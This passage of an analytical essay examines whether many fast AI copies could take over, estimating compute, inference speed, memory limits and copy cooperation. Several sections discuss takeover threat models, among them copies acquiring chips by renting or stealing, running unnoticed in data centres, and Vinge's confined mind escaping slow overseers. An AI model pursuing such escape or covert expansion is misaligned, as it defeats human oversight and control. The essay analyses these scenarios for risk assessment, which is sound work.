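| GPT-5's use of tokens on METR's tasks | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain running for 8 hours | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 350,000 |
| A brain running for 24 hours | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 100,000 |

Every row uses the same machines, so the results differ only because of how much computation a day's work is assumed to take. The brain estimate is a guess at the computation behind everything a brain does, including seeing and moving, and much of that has little to do with office work. Counting words, by contrast, leaves out the thinking people do without words, so it understates the computation needed to replace a person's day of work.

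METR's tasks are the best guide to how much computing power GPT-5 needs for work it could already do, because they compare the tokens used with a job that people have also done. But Karnofsky had in mind an AI that can do any remote job, and the tasks are a poor guide to that because nobody had such a system to measure. If the missing abilities need much larger models or much longer thinking, the computing power needed per copy could approach or exceed the brain estimate. OpenAI's 2025 machines would then run a few hundred thousand workers at most.

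### The same count with newer data

The amount of hardware has grown since that estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing to run products and half for research and training. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together had about 4.4 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, of which about 12 to 16 million were probably running.

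The median of 7 million workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 workers per H100. At that rate, the number of workers grows as follows.

| Chips used to run copies | H100-equivalents | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for running models, October 2025 estimate | 480,000 | 7 million |
| Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 870,000 | 13 million |
| All of OpenAI's chips | 1.74 million | 25 million |
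| All the chips of the five developers | 6.1 million | 90 million |
| All AI chips running worldwide | 12 to 16 million | 175 to 230 million |

The uncertainty of the original estimate applies to every row, so the true number could be about 18 times lower or 43 times higher. The table also assumes that newer models need as much computation as GPT-5 to do a day's work. They may need less for old tasks and more for the harder ones people now give them.

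At 15 workers per chip, Karnofsky's 300 million workers would need about 20 million H100s, or roughly every AI chip sold up to the end of 2025. No single company could have run that many. Ten or twenty million workers looks reasonable for OpenAI, as long as the models can do the work. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so by the end of the decade 300 million workers may need only a small part of it.

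### How the count changes as models grow

Karnofsky assumed that the hardware used to train an AI would be available to run copies of it afterwards. For language models, simple algebra gives the number of copies that hardware could run. The number depends on more than how many chips there are, because each copy of a more capable model may need more computing power.

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Writing one token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token of training text. For a model with *N* parameters that learns from *D* tokens,

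training cost ÷ cost of writing one token = 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*.

The hardware that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens can generate 60 trillion more with the same amount of computation, however large the model is. If training took 100 days, the hardware can generate 600 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 2.5 million AI workers each generating 240,000 tokens a day, or for 75,000 to 750,000 if they use tokens at the rate GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. In practice the number would be lower still, because the speed at which chips move data from memory often limits generation more than training.

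By the same formula, running 300 million AI workers for a year would take the hardware needed to train a model on about 9,000 trillion tokens. Karnofsky's total is so large because he imagines an AI that takes as much computation to train as to run for 300 million years. The less efficiently an AI learns, the more hardware its developer needs for training and can use afterwards. An AI that learned a profession from as little experience as a person needs would leave its developer with very little hardware to run copies.

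This limit applies only to the machines that did the training, and companies have other machines. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 most of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs.

Forecasts for later years depend heavily on how much computation each copy needs to run, so people who agree about the chips can still expect very different numbers of copies. Suppose one developer's machines can run a million copies of its model, and a later developer trains a model with 10,000 times as much computation, on machines that are 10,000 times as powerful. If each copy of the new model needs 10,000 times as much computation to run, the new machines can still run only a million. If each needs 100 times as much, as happens when developers enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, they can run 100 million. If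 each needs no more than before, they can run 10 billion.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the most detailed projection of this kind. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. Dean expected the leading company to have the equivalent of about 15 million H100s in the last quarter of that year and to use 6 per cent of them to run AI researchers. His table lists 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second. (His summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which is roughly two and a half times as much output.) The table's figures imply about 22 trillion tokens a day, close to the 19 trillion estimated for OpenAI in 2025. If a person's daily work takes 240,000 tokens, this output would equal the work of about 90 million people.

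Dean kept the share at 6 per cent because he thought AI labour would become so plentiful that the researchers would run short of chips for their experiments. A company in that position would gain little from filling its machines with copies, so it might run far fewer than its hardware could support.

Dean's hardware forecast has held up so far. He expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and an estimated 20 million or so chips had been sold by then. His population forecast depends on much more than hardware. He projects that during 2027 the most capable model will shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while improving from the level of a median researcher to far beyond any human, and chip counts can't show whether that is possible.

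### Models that reason at length

Many models do better on hard problems if they write out long reasoning before answering. Each extra token takes computation, so hardware that can run a million copies giving quick answers may run only a few thousand that reason at length. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a forum post, argues on these grounds that estimates of tens or hundreds of millions of copies could be far too high for the period just after AI matches top human experts.

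The post's example assumes a developer with $15 million an hour to spend on computing, and an AI that costs ten times as much as an expert paid $300 an hour. The budget covers 5,000 copies. They work around the clock, about four times a person's hours, so they do the work of

$15,000,000 ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 experts.

The $15 million came from taking OpenAI's computing budget of about $5 billion a year and tripling it three times. Spending has kept to that path. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is about $5.7 million an hour, which at the post's prices would buy the work of about 7,600 experts, enough for a large research institute but far too few to rival humanity.

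The tenfold price is an assumption, however, and existing systems cost much less than people on the tasks they can do. Epoch AI estimated that debugging that takes a programmer an hour, and might earn them $50 to $100, would cost between $1 and $10 with GPT-5. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude worked a combined 800 hours on a research problem in AI safety and used roughly $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22.50 an hour for each copy, or less if the $18,000 also covers the experiments they ran. At that price, a budget of $5.7 million an hour would pay for about 250,000 copies. High reasoning costs are therefore most likely to matter for the hardest work, which AI has only just become able to do.

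The cost of running AI may also fall quickly. *Inference compute scaling* compares GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini, which was trained about a year and a half later, was perhaps equally capable overall and was roughly a hundred times cheaper. This unusually striking case implies that the cost of a given ability fell about twentyfold a year. If costs fell fiftyfold in a year, a budget that paid for 20,000 expert-level AI workers would pay for a million a year later. The author thought that AI working on its own efficiency might speed this up and guessed, in a later comment, that the period when such workers are scarce could last three months or less.

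During that period, a developer could run either many moderately good copies or a few excellent ones. By the time the hardware could run many expert-level copies, it might also be able to run a few systems well above any human expert. In that case, the large amount of computing power needed for reasoning would make the first dangerous population smaller and smarter, which is closer to Bostrom's scenario than to Karnofsky's. People could also study the small population before it grew, though they couldn't learn much in three months.

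### Who has the chips and the power

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from firms such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own most of theirs, and SpaceXAI relies mainly on its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates in its review of frontier labs that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. The remaining chips ran open models from other developers, recommendation systems for social media and image generators, among other things.

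A population of copies would have to rent, steal or build more hardware to grow beyond its developer's machines. An AI that could do any remote job could probably earn enough to outbid most other customers. But chips are already scarce. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises research suggesting that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Copies with a great deal of money could take chips from other users within weeks, but getting new chips would take much longer.

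New chips depend on a few factories. Dean expected two stages of manufacture to limit growth through 2027: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory and is done mainly by TSMC in Taiwan, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, led by SK Hynix. He projected that chip output would grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year during this period, and that the supply of silicon wafers would then slow growth to about 1.25 a year. Total computing power grows faster than the number of chips because each generation of chips is more powerful, and so far it has outpaced his forecast.

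Money is another limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The two leading companies have been able to expand faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI considers a case in which they start with 20 per cent of the world's chips and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would hold about 80 per cent within five years and then have to slow to the industry's pace. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power each year after that, world spending would have to more than double annually, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

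Electricity looks like a weaker constraint on the number of copies. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, a little over a kilowatt for each H100-equivalent chip. At 15 human-equivalent workers per chip, each worker needs about 75 watts, and 300 million would need about 22 gigawatts. OpenAI forecasts capacity in the low tens of gigawatts for 2027, and Dean expected AI data centres worldwide to draw about 60 gigawatts by the end of that year.

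Limits on chips and power make it hard to run hundreds of millions of copies in the near future, but they would do little to prevent tens of thousands. The 12,000 minds in Sotala's cautious estimate, at the 10¹³ operations a second he allowed for each, would need only about 120 H100s running at full speed, or perhaps 2,000 at the efficiency chips achieve in practice when running models. Many data centres could hold that many chips without anyone outside noticing.

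### What the copies can do

A human-equivalent worker matches a human only on tasks the model can do. Seven million of them could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do, however much was spent on running it.

The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR hired programmers and timed them to get these lengths, according to Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program for testing stock trades by writing special code for graphics chips, takes people about eight hours. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could manage tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could manage ones that take around three hours.

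According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found in 2026 that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. METR described this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so the true figure may be much higher. In less than a year, the jobs for which copies can be counted as workers have therefore grown from a morning's programming to at least two working days' worth.

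A horizon of 16 hours still leaves plenty of human work out of reach. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in any hour of a task, and finishes 16-hour tasks half the time, it would finish a one-month project of 160 working hours only once in 2¹⁰ attempts, or about one in a thousand. A thousand copies might produce one success, which someone would then have to identify. This is a rough estimate, because real failures don't occur at a steady rate and breaking the project into checked stages would help a lot. But it shows how millions of copies working on short tasks can be equivalent to only thousands on long ones.

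METR's tasks were also largely software problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticised readers who took METR's original study as confirmation that AI would soon replace most remote workers. A horizon measured on software tasks may not hold for running a business or negotiating a contract, which a takeover would presumably also involve.

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Agents are copies of a model that carry out jobs over many steps. Anthropic judged that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, and did none of it with full autonomy. METR reviewed the company's internal data that autumn. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is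 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of the review's conclusions was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

One of these agents might do more work than a person when busy and much less when idle, so the agent count can't be read as a number of human-equivalent workers. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If that total covers the same agents as the count, each made about one decision every 80 seconds on average, so many may spend much of their time waiting for programs to run. The agent count also leaves out other internal platforms and all of Anthropic's customers.

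Anthropic's platform ran about 30,000 copies in August, far fewer than the company's hardware would allow. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, enough to run some 17 million human-equivalent workers at the rate estimated for GPT-5. Dean's scenario has 300,000 copies doing research at the leading company in early 2027. If a later model could do the research work that current models can't, Anthropic could reach that number by reassigning chips it already rents, without building a new data centre that outsiders would see.

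## How fast digital minds think, and what bandwidth allows

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is an upload running on fast hardware. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes, he supposed that it ran 10,000 times faster than a biological brain. It could then read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem to such a mind to move in slow motion. If a friend dropped a teacup, the mind running at 10,000 times our speed could watch it fall for several hours. (This is a little generous. A cup falling from a metre up lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would be 75 minutes for the mind.)

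Nobody has built such a mind, so these multipliers are assumptions. The best available test is to measure how fast companies' current language models run.

A fair round figure for the speed of a frontier model in 2026 is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, a second. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed, price and ability of AI models, has published several speeds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It gives 45 tokens a second in one reading at the highest reasoning setting, 54 on its Spanish page about the release, and 71 on its Korean page about the model. Such readings depend partly on how busy the provider's machines are. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed.

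### The human yardstick

Comparing the speed of digital minds with that of humans requires an estimate of how fast people think, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI puts it at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. It considered counting the words people speak or write instead, but expected the result to be too low because people think much more than they say.

In his forecast for AI 2027, Dean treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words a second. Epoch AI's figure for human speed is lower, which makes 500 words a second about 79 times as fast as a human. The table compares a model that writes 50 tokens a second with four human speeds. The typing and speaking rates are rough everyday values.

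| Human activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Speed advantage of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 40 | 0.9 | 56 times |
| Speaking | 150 | 3.3 | 15 times |
| Thinking, Epoch AI's figure | 380 | 8.4 | 6 times |
| Thinking, Dean's figure | 600 | 13.3 | 4 times |

Epoch AI's yardstick is more reasonable than a comparison with a typist, which makes models look faster. By Epoch's measure, Astra writes at 5 to 9 times human speed and Claude Opus 5 in fast mode at about 16 times, near the bottom of the 10-to-100 range Amodei expected. A mind running at Bostrom's 10,000 times human speed would have to produce more than 80,000 tokens a second.

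### Why memory limits a single train of thought

A modern chip can do about a thousand trillion operations a second, but a model running on such chips writes only 50 tokens in that time because the chips spend most of their time fetching data.

1. The model's parameters sit in the chip's main memory. They take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and the fast storage next to the processor holds only a small fraction of that.
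2. To write one token, the processor needs every parameter in use, so the chip has to move all of them out of main memory.
3. The chip also has to move the copy's working memory, which engineers call the KV cache. This holds the results of earlier calculations on everything the copy has read and written so far.
4. Each token depends on the one before it. The chip therefore can't start on the next token until it has finished this one, and then it has to move everything again.

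Copies running on the same chip can share each reading of the parameters, but every copy has its own working memory. If the parameters take up *W* gigabytes, each copy's working memory takes up *K*, and the chip moves *B* gigabytes a second, then with *b* copies

tokens per second for each copy ≤ *B* / (*W* + *bK*).

Suppose the model takes up 50 GB, each copy has 2 GB of working memory, and the chip moves 3,350 GB a second, roughly the rate of an H100. One copy can write at most 3,350 ÷ 52 ≈ 64 tokens a second. Ten copies can write about 48 each.

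| Copies on the chip | Data moved for each step | Tokens a second for each copy | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 GB | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 60 GB | 56 | 279 |
| 10 | 70 GB | 48 | 479 |
| 15 | 80 GB | 42 | 628 |

The speeds in the table are upper limits. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumed that an H100 sustains about 75 per cent of its advertised memory bandwidth, which would lower every speed by a quarter.

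The processor is almost idle when the chip runs a single copy. If each parameter takes up one byte, writing a token needs about 100 billion operations. An H100 could do these in a ten-thousandth of a second, but moving the data takes more than 150 times as long. Operators therefore run many copies on a chip. In the table, fifteen copies produce nearly ten times as much text as one, though each runs a third slower.

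Running extra copies at once slows each copy more if the model is a "mixture of experts", as many large models are. Such a model has many groups of parameters and uses only some of them for any one token. Suppose the 50 GB model consists of eight such groups and each token needs one. A single copy then has to move about 8 GB at each step and could write around 400 tokens a second. Ten copies will usually need different groups. By Erdil's formula, they would together need about 74 per cent of the parameters at each step, and each copy's speed would fall to about 59 tokens a second.

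The limit applies to writing much more than to reading. When a model reads a book, all the words are available from the start, so the chip can process many of them each time it fetches the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ operations to read a book of 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens. Eight H100s at half their peak speed could do this in about ten seconds, which is close to what Bostrom imagined for a mind running at 10,000 times our speed. But the same model can't write a thesis at that speed, because it has to produce one token after another.

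### When the memory fills

An H100's 80 GB of memory can hold the 50 GB model and 2 GB of working memory for each of fifteen copies. A sixteenth copy must wait unless the operator reduces how much the copies remember or moves some working memory to slower storage. Dean expected that using slower storage would slow the copies down significantly.

A copy also needs more working memory as it thinks. Erdil calculated that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, needs about 360 kilobytes for every token it holds in memory. With 2 GB of working memory, a copy could hold about 5,600 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. At 100,000 tokens it would need 36 GB, and if more than about seven copies of that size run together, the chips spend more time moving working memory than parameters.

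DeepSeek-V3 compresses its working memory to about 60 kilobytes a token, a sixth of what Mistral's format uses, in exchange for more arithmetic. A copy that wrote as much as a person thinks in a working day, 240,000 tokens, would still fill about 14 GB. In Mistral's format it would fill 86 GB, more than an H100 can hold. A copy can write itself a summary and discard the rest, as people do, but it risks discarding something it later needs.

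### Using more chips for one copy

An operator can split one model across several chips. Each chip holds and moves only its own slice of the parameters, so eight chips can move them all in an eighth of the time. Adding chips can't speed up a copy of the model indefinitely, though, because moving parameters isn't the only limit on its speed.

The chips have to combine their results, though, and Erdil found that this is what sets the limit. A language model works in layers, each using the output of the last, and chips sharing a large model usually have to exchange results about four times in every layer. Each exchange takes only a few millionths of a second, but the exchanges happen one after another, and they take longer when more chips take part. In a simplified version of Erdil's model,

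time per token = (layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1)) + *W* / (*NB*),

where *N* is the number of chips. The time spent moving parameters falls as the operator adds chips, while the time spent on exchanges rises. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and takes up 140 GB, the formula gives about 155 tokens a second on eight H100s and 234 on 26, the best possible number. On a hundred chips the speed drops back to about 160. Beyond a certain point, extra chips can only run more copies.

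Larger models are slower even with the best number of chips. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the speed of a model that uses all its parameters for every token is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Starting from 400 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule gives 135 for one with 70 billion and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both figures roughly matched the fastest services on Nvidia chips in 2024. If greater ability requires a model a hundred times larger, that model will write about a tenth as fast on the same kind of chip. If developers fit the same ability into a smaller model, it will be faster and cheaper.

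Because exchanges take up so much of the time, faster memory helps less than the earlier arithmetic suggests. Erdil estimated that doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by 20 per cent at most when the copies are not remembering much. Groq's specialised chips move up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times as much as an H100, yet in 2024 its service was generally only two to three times faster than the best one using Nvidia's chips. Each Groq chip holds 230 megabytes, so the 50 GB model would need more than two hundred of them.

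Cerebras builds a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. Dean lists its bandwidth at 21,000 terabytes a second, about 5,800 times that of an H100, and keeping the exchanges on one wafer should make them much quicker too. But the wafer has only 44 GB of memory, too little even for the 50 GB model. Groq's results also suggest that bandwidth figures like this can't be converted directly into thinking speeds.

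Developers can also get more than one token from each pass through memory. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the predictions up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. If it accepts each prediction with a probability of 0.8, Erdil's formula gives about 3.4 tokens per check when the small model predicts five ahead. At that acceptance rate, the average can't exceed five, however far ahead the small model predicts. After allowing for the time the small model takes, Erdil put the realistic gain at about a factor of two.

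A more radical method is to generate many tokens together and refine them, as diffusion language models do. Inception claimed that its diffusion model, Mercury 2, produced 1,009 tokens a second on Nvidia chips, while AI := Driven (2026), a site that tracks AI releases, reported an independent measurement of about 655. By June 2026, MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a ranking that repeats Artificial Analysis's measurements, listed it at 1,075, which would be nearly 130 times human speed. The next model in the ranking, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-120b, ran at 358. Some models can therefore run at a hundred times human speed on existing hardware, but the frontier models, which matter most for a takeover, run at a small fraction of that.

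New hardware has increased the speed of a given model slowly. Erdil found that, across three generations of Nvidia chips from the V100 to the H100, speed rose by about 25 per cent per generation at the same cost per token. At that rate, and with no other improvements, going from 6 times human speed to 10,000 times would take more than thirty generations. Smaller models and specialised chips could reduce that number considerably, but Bostrom's faster minds would probably need a very different kind of machine.

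### Trading speed against numbers

An operator with a fixed set of chips has to choose between more copies and faster ones. Dean worked through an example with a model of 10 trillion parameters and a thousand of the large, specialised chips that he expected a leading company to have in 2027. With one model on each chip and as many copies as the memory could hold, the company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. It could instead spread each model over ten chips, run ten copies on each group of chips, and have 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but there would be only 1/440 as many, and their total output would be about a fifteenth as large.

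Even that speed may be optimistic, because Dean assumed that communication between the chips would cause no delay. His model has 250 layers, so with four exchanges per layer it would need 1,000 exchanges per token. If each exchange took one microsecond, the speed would fall from 1,350 tokens a second to under 600. At 6.8 microseconds, the minimum Erdil gives for Nvidia's low-latency software, it would fall to about 130. Dean's own forecast for early 2027 was a compromise of 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second, about 28 times human speed by Epoch AI's measure.

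Customers already face a version of this choice between speed and numbers. When Anthropic offered a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that it was 2.5 times faster at six times the normal price per token. A fast copy writes 2.5 times as many tokens in an hour, at six times the price for each, so an hour of its work costs fifteen times as much. The same budget would pay for one fast copy or fifteen ordinary ones. Prices include profit and may not track costs closely, but the higher price per token for speed is consistent with the engineering.

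So the argument from speed and numbers can't rest on multiplying the largest population from one estimate by the highest speed from another. The 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI would keep about 4.4 million copies writing at 50 tokens a second. If making each copy 2.5 times faster used fifteen times the hardware, the same machines could run only about 300,000 copies.

A population of digital minds could include a few fast copies to make urgent decisions and many slower ones to do work that can wait. Grace noted in *Superintelligence 5* that a group may gain from having members who know different things and approach problems differently. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so they would have less of that advantage than a human group. How well they could share the work also depends on the bandwidth between them.

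### Writing quickly and finishing quickly

Tokens per second measures how quickly a copy writes. What matters in a contest is how soon it finishes, and that also depends on how much it has to write. A model that writes ten times faster than another but needs ten times as many tokens gains nothing. Leaving aside time spent waiting,

finishing advantage = (model's tokens per second ÷ person's) ÷ (model's tokens for the job ÷ person's).

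By Epoch AI's measure, a person thinks about 30,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks that take a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, six times the human rate, a model would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours, which ranges from nearly twice as fast as a person to more than five times slower. GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, writes 195 tokens a second in the MEO Advisors ranking and would need between 9 and 85 minutes. These times are too long if the token counts include text the model read, because models read quickly. Still, the speed advantage is much smaller in finished work than in raw output, and on some tasks there may be none.

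Astra's two highest reasoning settings write at almost the same speed, but one takes about twice as long to finish a task. Artificial Analysis recorded 45 tokens a second and 19.2 minutes per task at Max, compared with 47 tokens a second and 9.4 minutes at Xhigh. The extra time raised the model's score on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index from 55 to 57. Some users would rather save the time than gain the points. Dubach (2026), in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, compared every reasoning setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and chose High in fast mode for daily work over the settings that reason for longer.

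A model can finish tasks sooner without generating text any faster. OpenAI reported that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks done by operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. OpenAI also improved the software that lets its models operate a computer, and on another benchmark the model and software improvements together made tasks 1.9 times faster. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that someone who tracks only tokens per second could miss gains in speed.

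Amdahl's law also applies to a single mind that has to wait for other processes. Suppose a copy spends an hour fixing a program, with 45 minutes spent reasoning and writing code and 15 minutes waiting for automatic tests to run. In the law's terms, *f* is 0.75 and *n* is how many times faster the copy thinks. If the copy thinks ten times faster, the job takes 19.5 minutes, an overall speedup of about three. If it thinks 10,000 times faster, the job still takes just over 15 minutes, because the tests run no faster. The operator could speed up the tests by running them on more machines, but then some other step would limit the speedup. Work that also needs experiments or deliveries outside the computer would involve further waiting.

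Sotala described how speed might nevertheless build on itself. In a "speed explosion", digital researchers would design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation sooner. He noted that this would continue only until it reached a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the machines, or some more fundamental barrier.

### The fast dog

Another objection, which more bandwidth would not answer, is that speed alone may not make a mind more insightful. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction author Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would be better in kind. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

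In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that faster thinking alone would not cause runaway growth in machine intelligence. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training as well as on speed. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but not simply because their processors ran faster. Bostrom partly agreed, since he thought that better mental architecture and better learning might matter even more than processing power.

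Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has tried the experiment. He thought a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, and he pointed to people who have lost much of their brain and still think almost normally. He also noted that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The dog claim is a guess, as he more or less admitted. The processor is a better example, but it supports Walsh's argument as much as Yampolskiy's. Speed makes live speech recognition possible only because someone has already written a program that recognises speech, and as far as anyone knows, a dog has no such program for chess.

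Human-level minds do have the abilities a takeover would require. People find flaws in software, run companies, raise money, plan campaigns and persuade others to join them. A digital mind that could do these things as well as a capable person could do them sooner without any new kind of insight. The objection therefore weakens a prediction of runaway intelligence more than it weakens the argument from speed and numbers, which assumes only human ability.

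Vinge thought that speed alone could be dangerous. To argue against trying to confine a superhuman machine, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, a year of planning by the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the masters. At 50 times human speed it lasts a week, and at six times it lasts two months, which gives the masters time to inspect the locks. The argument is convincing at a ratio of a million, but much less so at the speeds companies have reached.

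The reply to Walsh also depends on the task. If a model can already do what a skilled person does, running it faster gets the same result sooner. But a model that fails at a task however long it works is like Walsh's dog, and more speed won't help until someone improves the model.

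## Whether copies cooperate and can divide the work

The premise that the copies cooperate assumes both that they want the same outcome and that they can divide the work efficiently. Copies may share an aim but get in each other's way, or be well organised but come into conflict when their interests differ.

### The case for a shared aim

Olson's account of why large groups fail to act concerns goods that everyone enjoys once somebody has paid for them, such as a law that helps a whole industry. Suppose a contribution costs one member *c* and brings the group a total benefit *b*, spread evenly over *n* members. A selfish member contributes only if

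*b*/*n* > *c*.

If an hour of one member's work saves a group 100 hours, split equally, a member of a group of ten gets ten hours back and does the work. A member of a group of a thousand gets back only six minutes and leaves the work to someone else, although all of them would gain if everyone did their hour. Small groups therefore often have an advantage over large ones. Sotala gives the example of a large company that lobbies for a helpful law because its share of the benefit covers the cost, while smaller companies in its industry pay nothing.

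Copies that cared only about the group's total would contribute whenever *b* > *c*, however large the group. Sotala's case for perfect cooperation depends on whether such minds are possible. Evolution gave people an interest in their own survival, and almost any agent has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't work towards a goal once it no longer exists. But if other copies will carry on the same work, losing one copy hardly affects progress towards the goal. Sotala concluded that designers might build minds with no self-interest, and that a group of them would need no system for catching cheats.

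Uploads are a harder case because they would start out with human self-interest. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolutionary pressures on related uploads would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An upload might accept deletion as long as other copies of it survived. Such a group could make full use of the rested snapshots and mass trials that Sotala described, because both involve deleting copies. Shulman thought superorganisms might increase the risk of overriding human values, but might also help solve problems that need worldwide coordination.

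His argument is about selection, so it requires many competing groups and time for the more united ones to win. It also implies loyalty only within a group, so two superorganisms descended from different people could be as hostile to each other as two armies.

### Why copies may want different things

Identical minds can have opposed interests. If a person who wants to be rich is copied, each copy wants the money for itself, because "me" in the wish "make me rich" refers to a different copy in each case. The copies would not have this conflict if the person wanted a particular hospital to be rich instead. Sotala's perfect cooperation requires goals like the hospital one, which mean the same thing whichever copy holds them, and copying a mind does not give it such goals. Operators generally give each copy of an AI its own job, and training that rewards a copy only for that job could teach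 it to care about its own result.

Copies also diverge with experience. An upload's memories would change permanently, as a person's do. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so its copies differ only in what they have read and written since they started. That can be enough to put them in conflict, as when a buyer tells one copy to get the lowest price and a seller tells another to get the highest.

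Hanson expects copied minds to compete. In Sotala's summary of his work, employers copy whichever mind accepts the lowest wage until demand for that type of worker is met, and wages fall to the cost of running the hardware. Each copy is then poor, and although the copies together control a great deal of wealth, they can use it as a group only if they pool it. Hanson later replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, where he treats the superorganism paper as an auxiliary argument for the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Competition is compatible with superorganisms, since united groups of copies could compete as companies do, and such a world would have many centres of power.

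### Playing against a copy

Copies that each care only about their own interests might still cooperate, because each has unusually good evidence about what the other will do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time and without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

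Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more, 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Two selfish players who reason this way both defect and end up with 1 point each. Now suppose a player faces an exact copy of itself, and the copy will make the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. Then

expected points from cooperating = 3*p*,

expected points from defecting = 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

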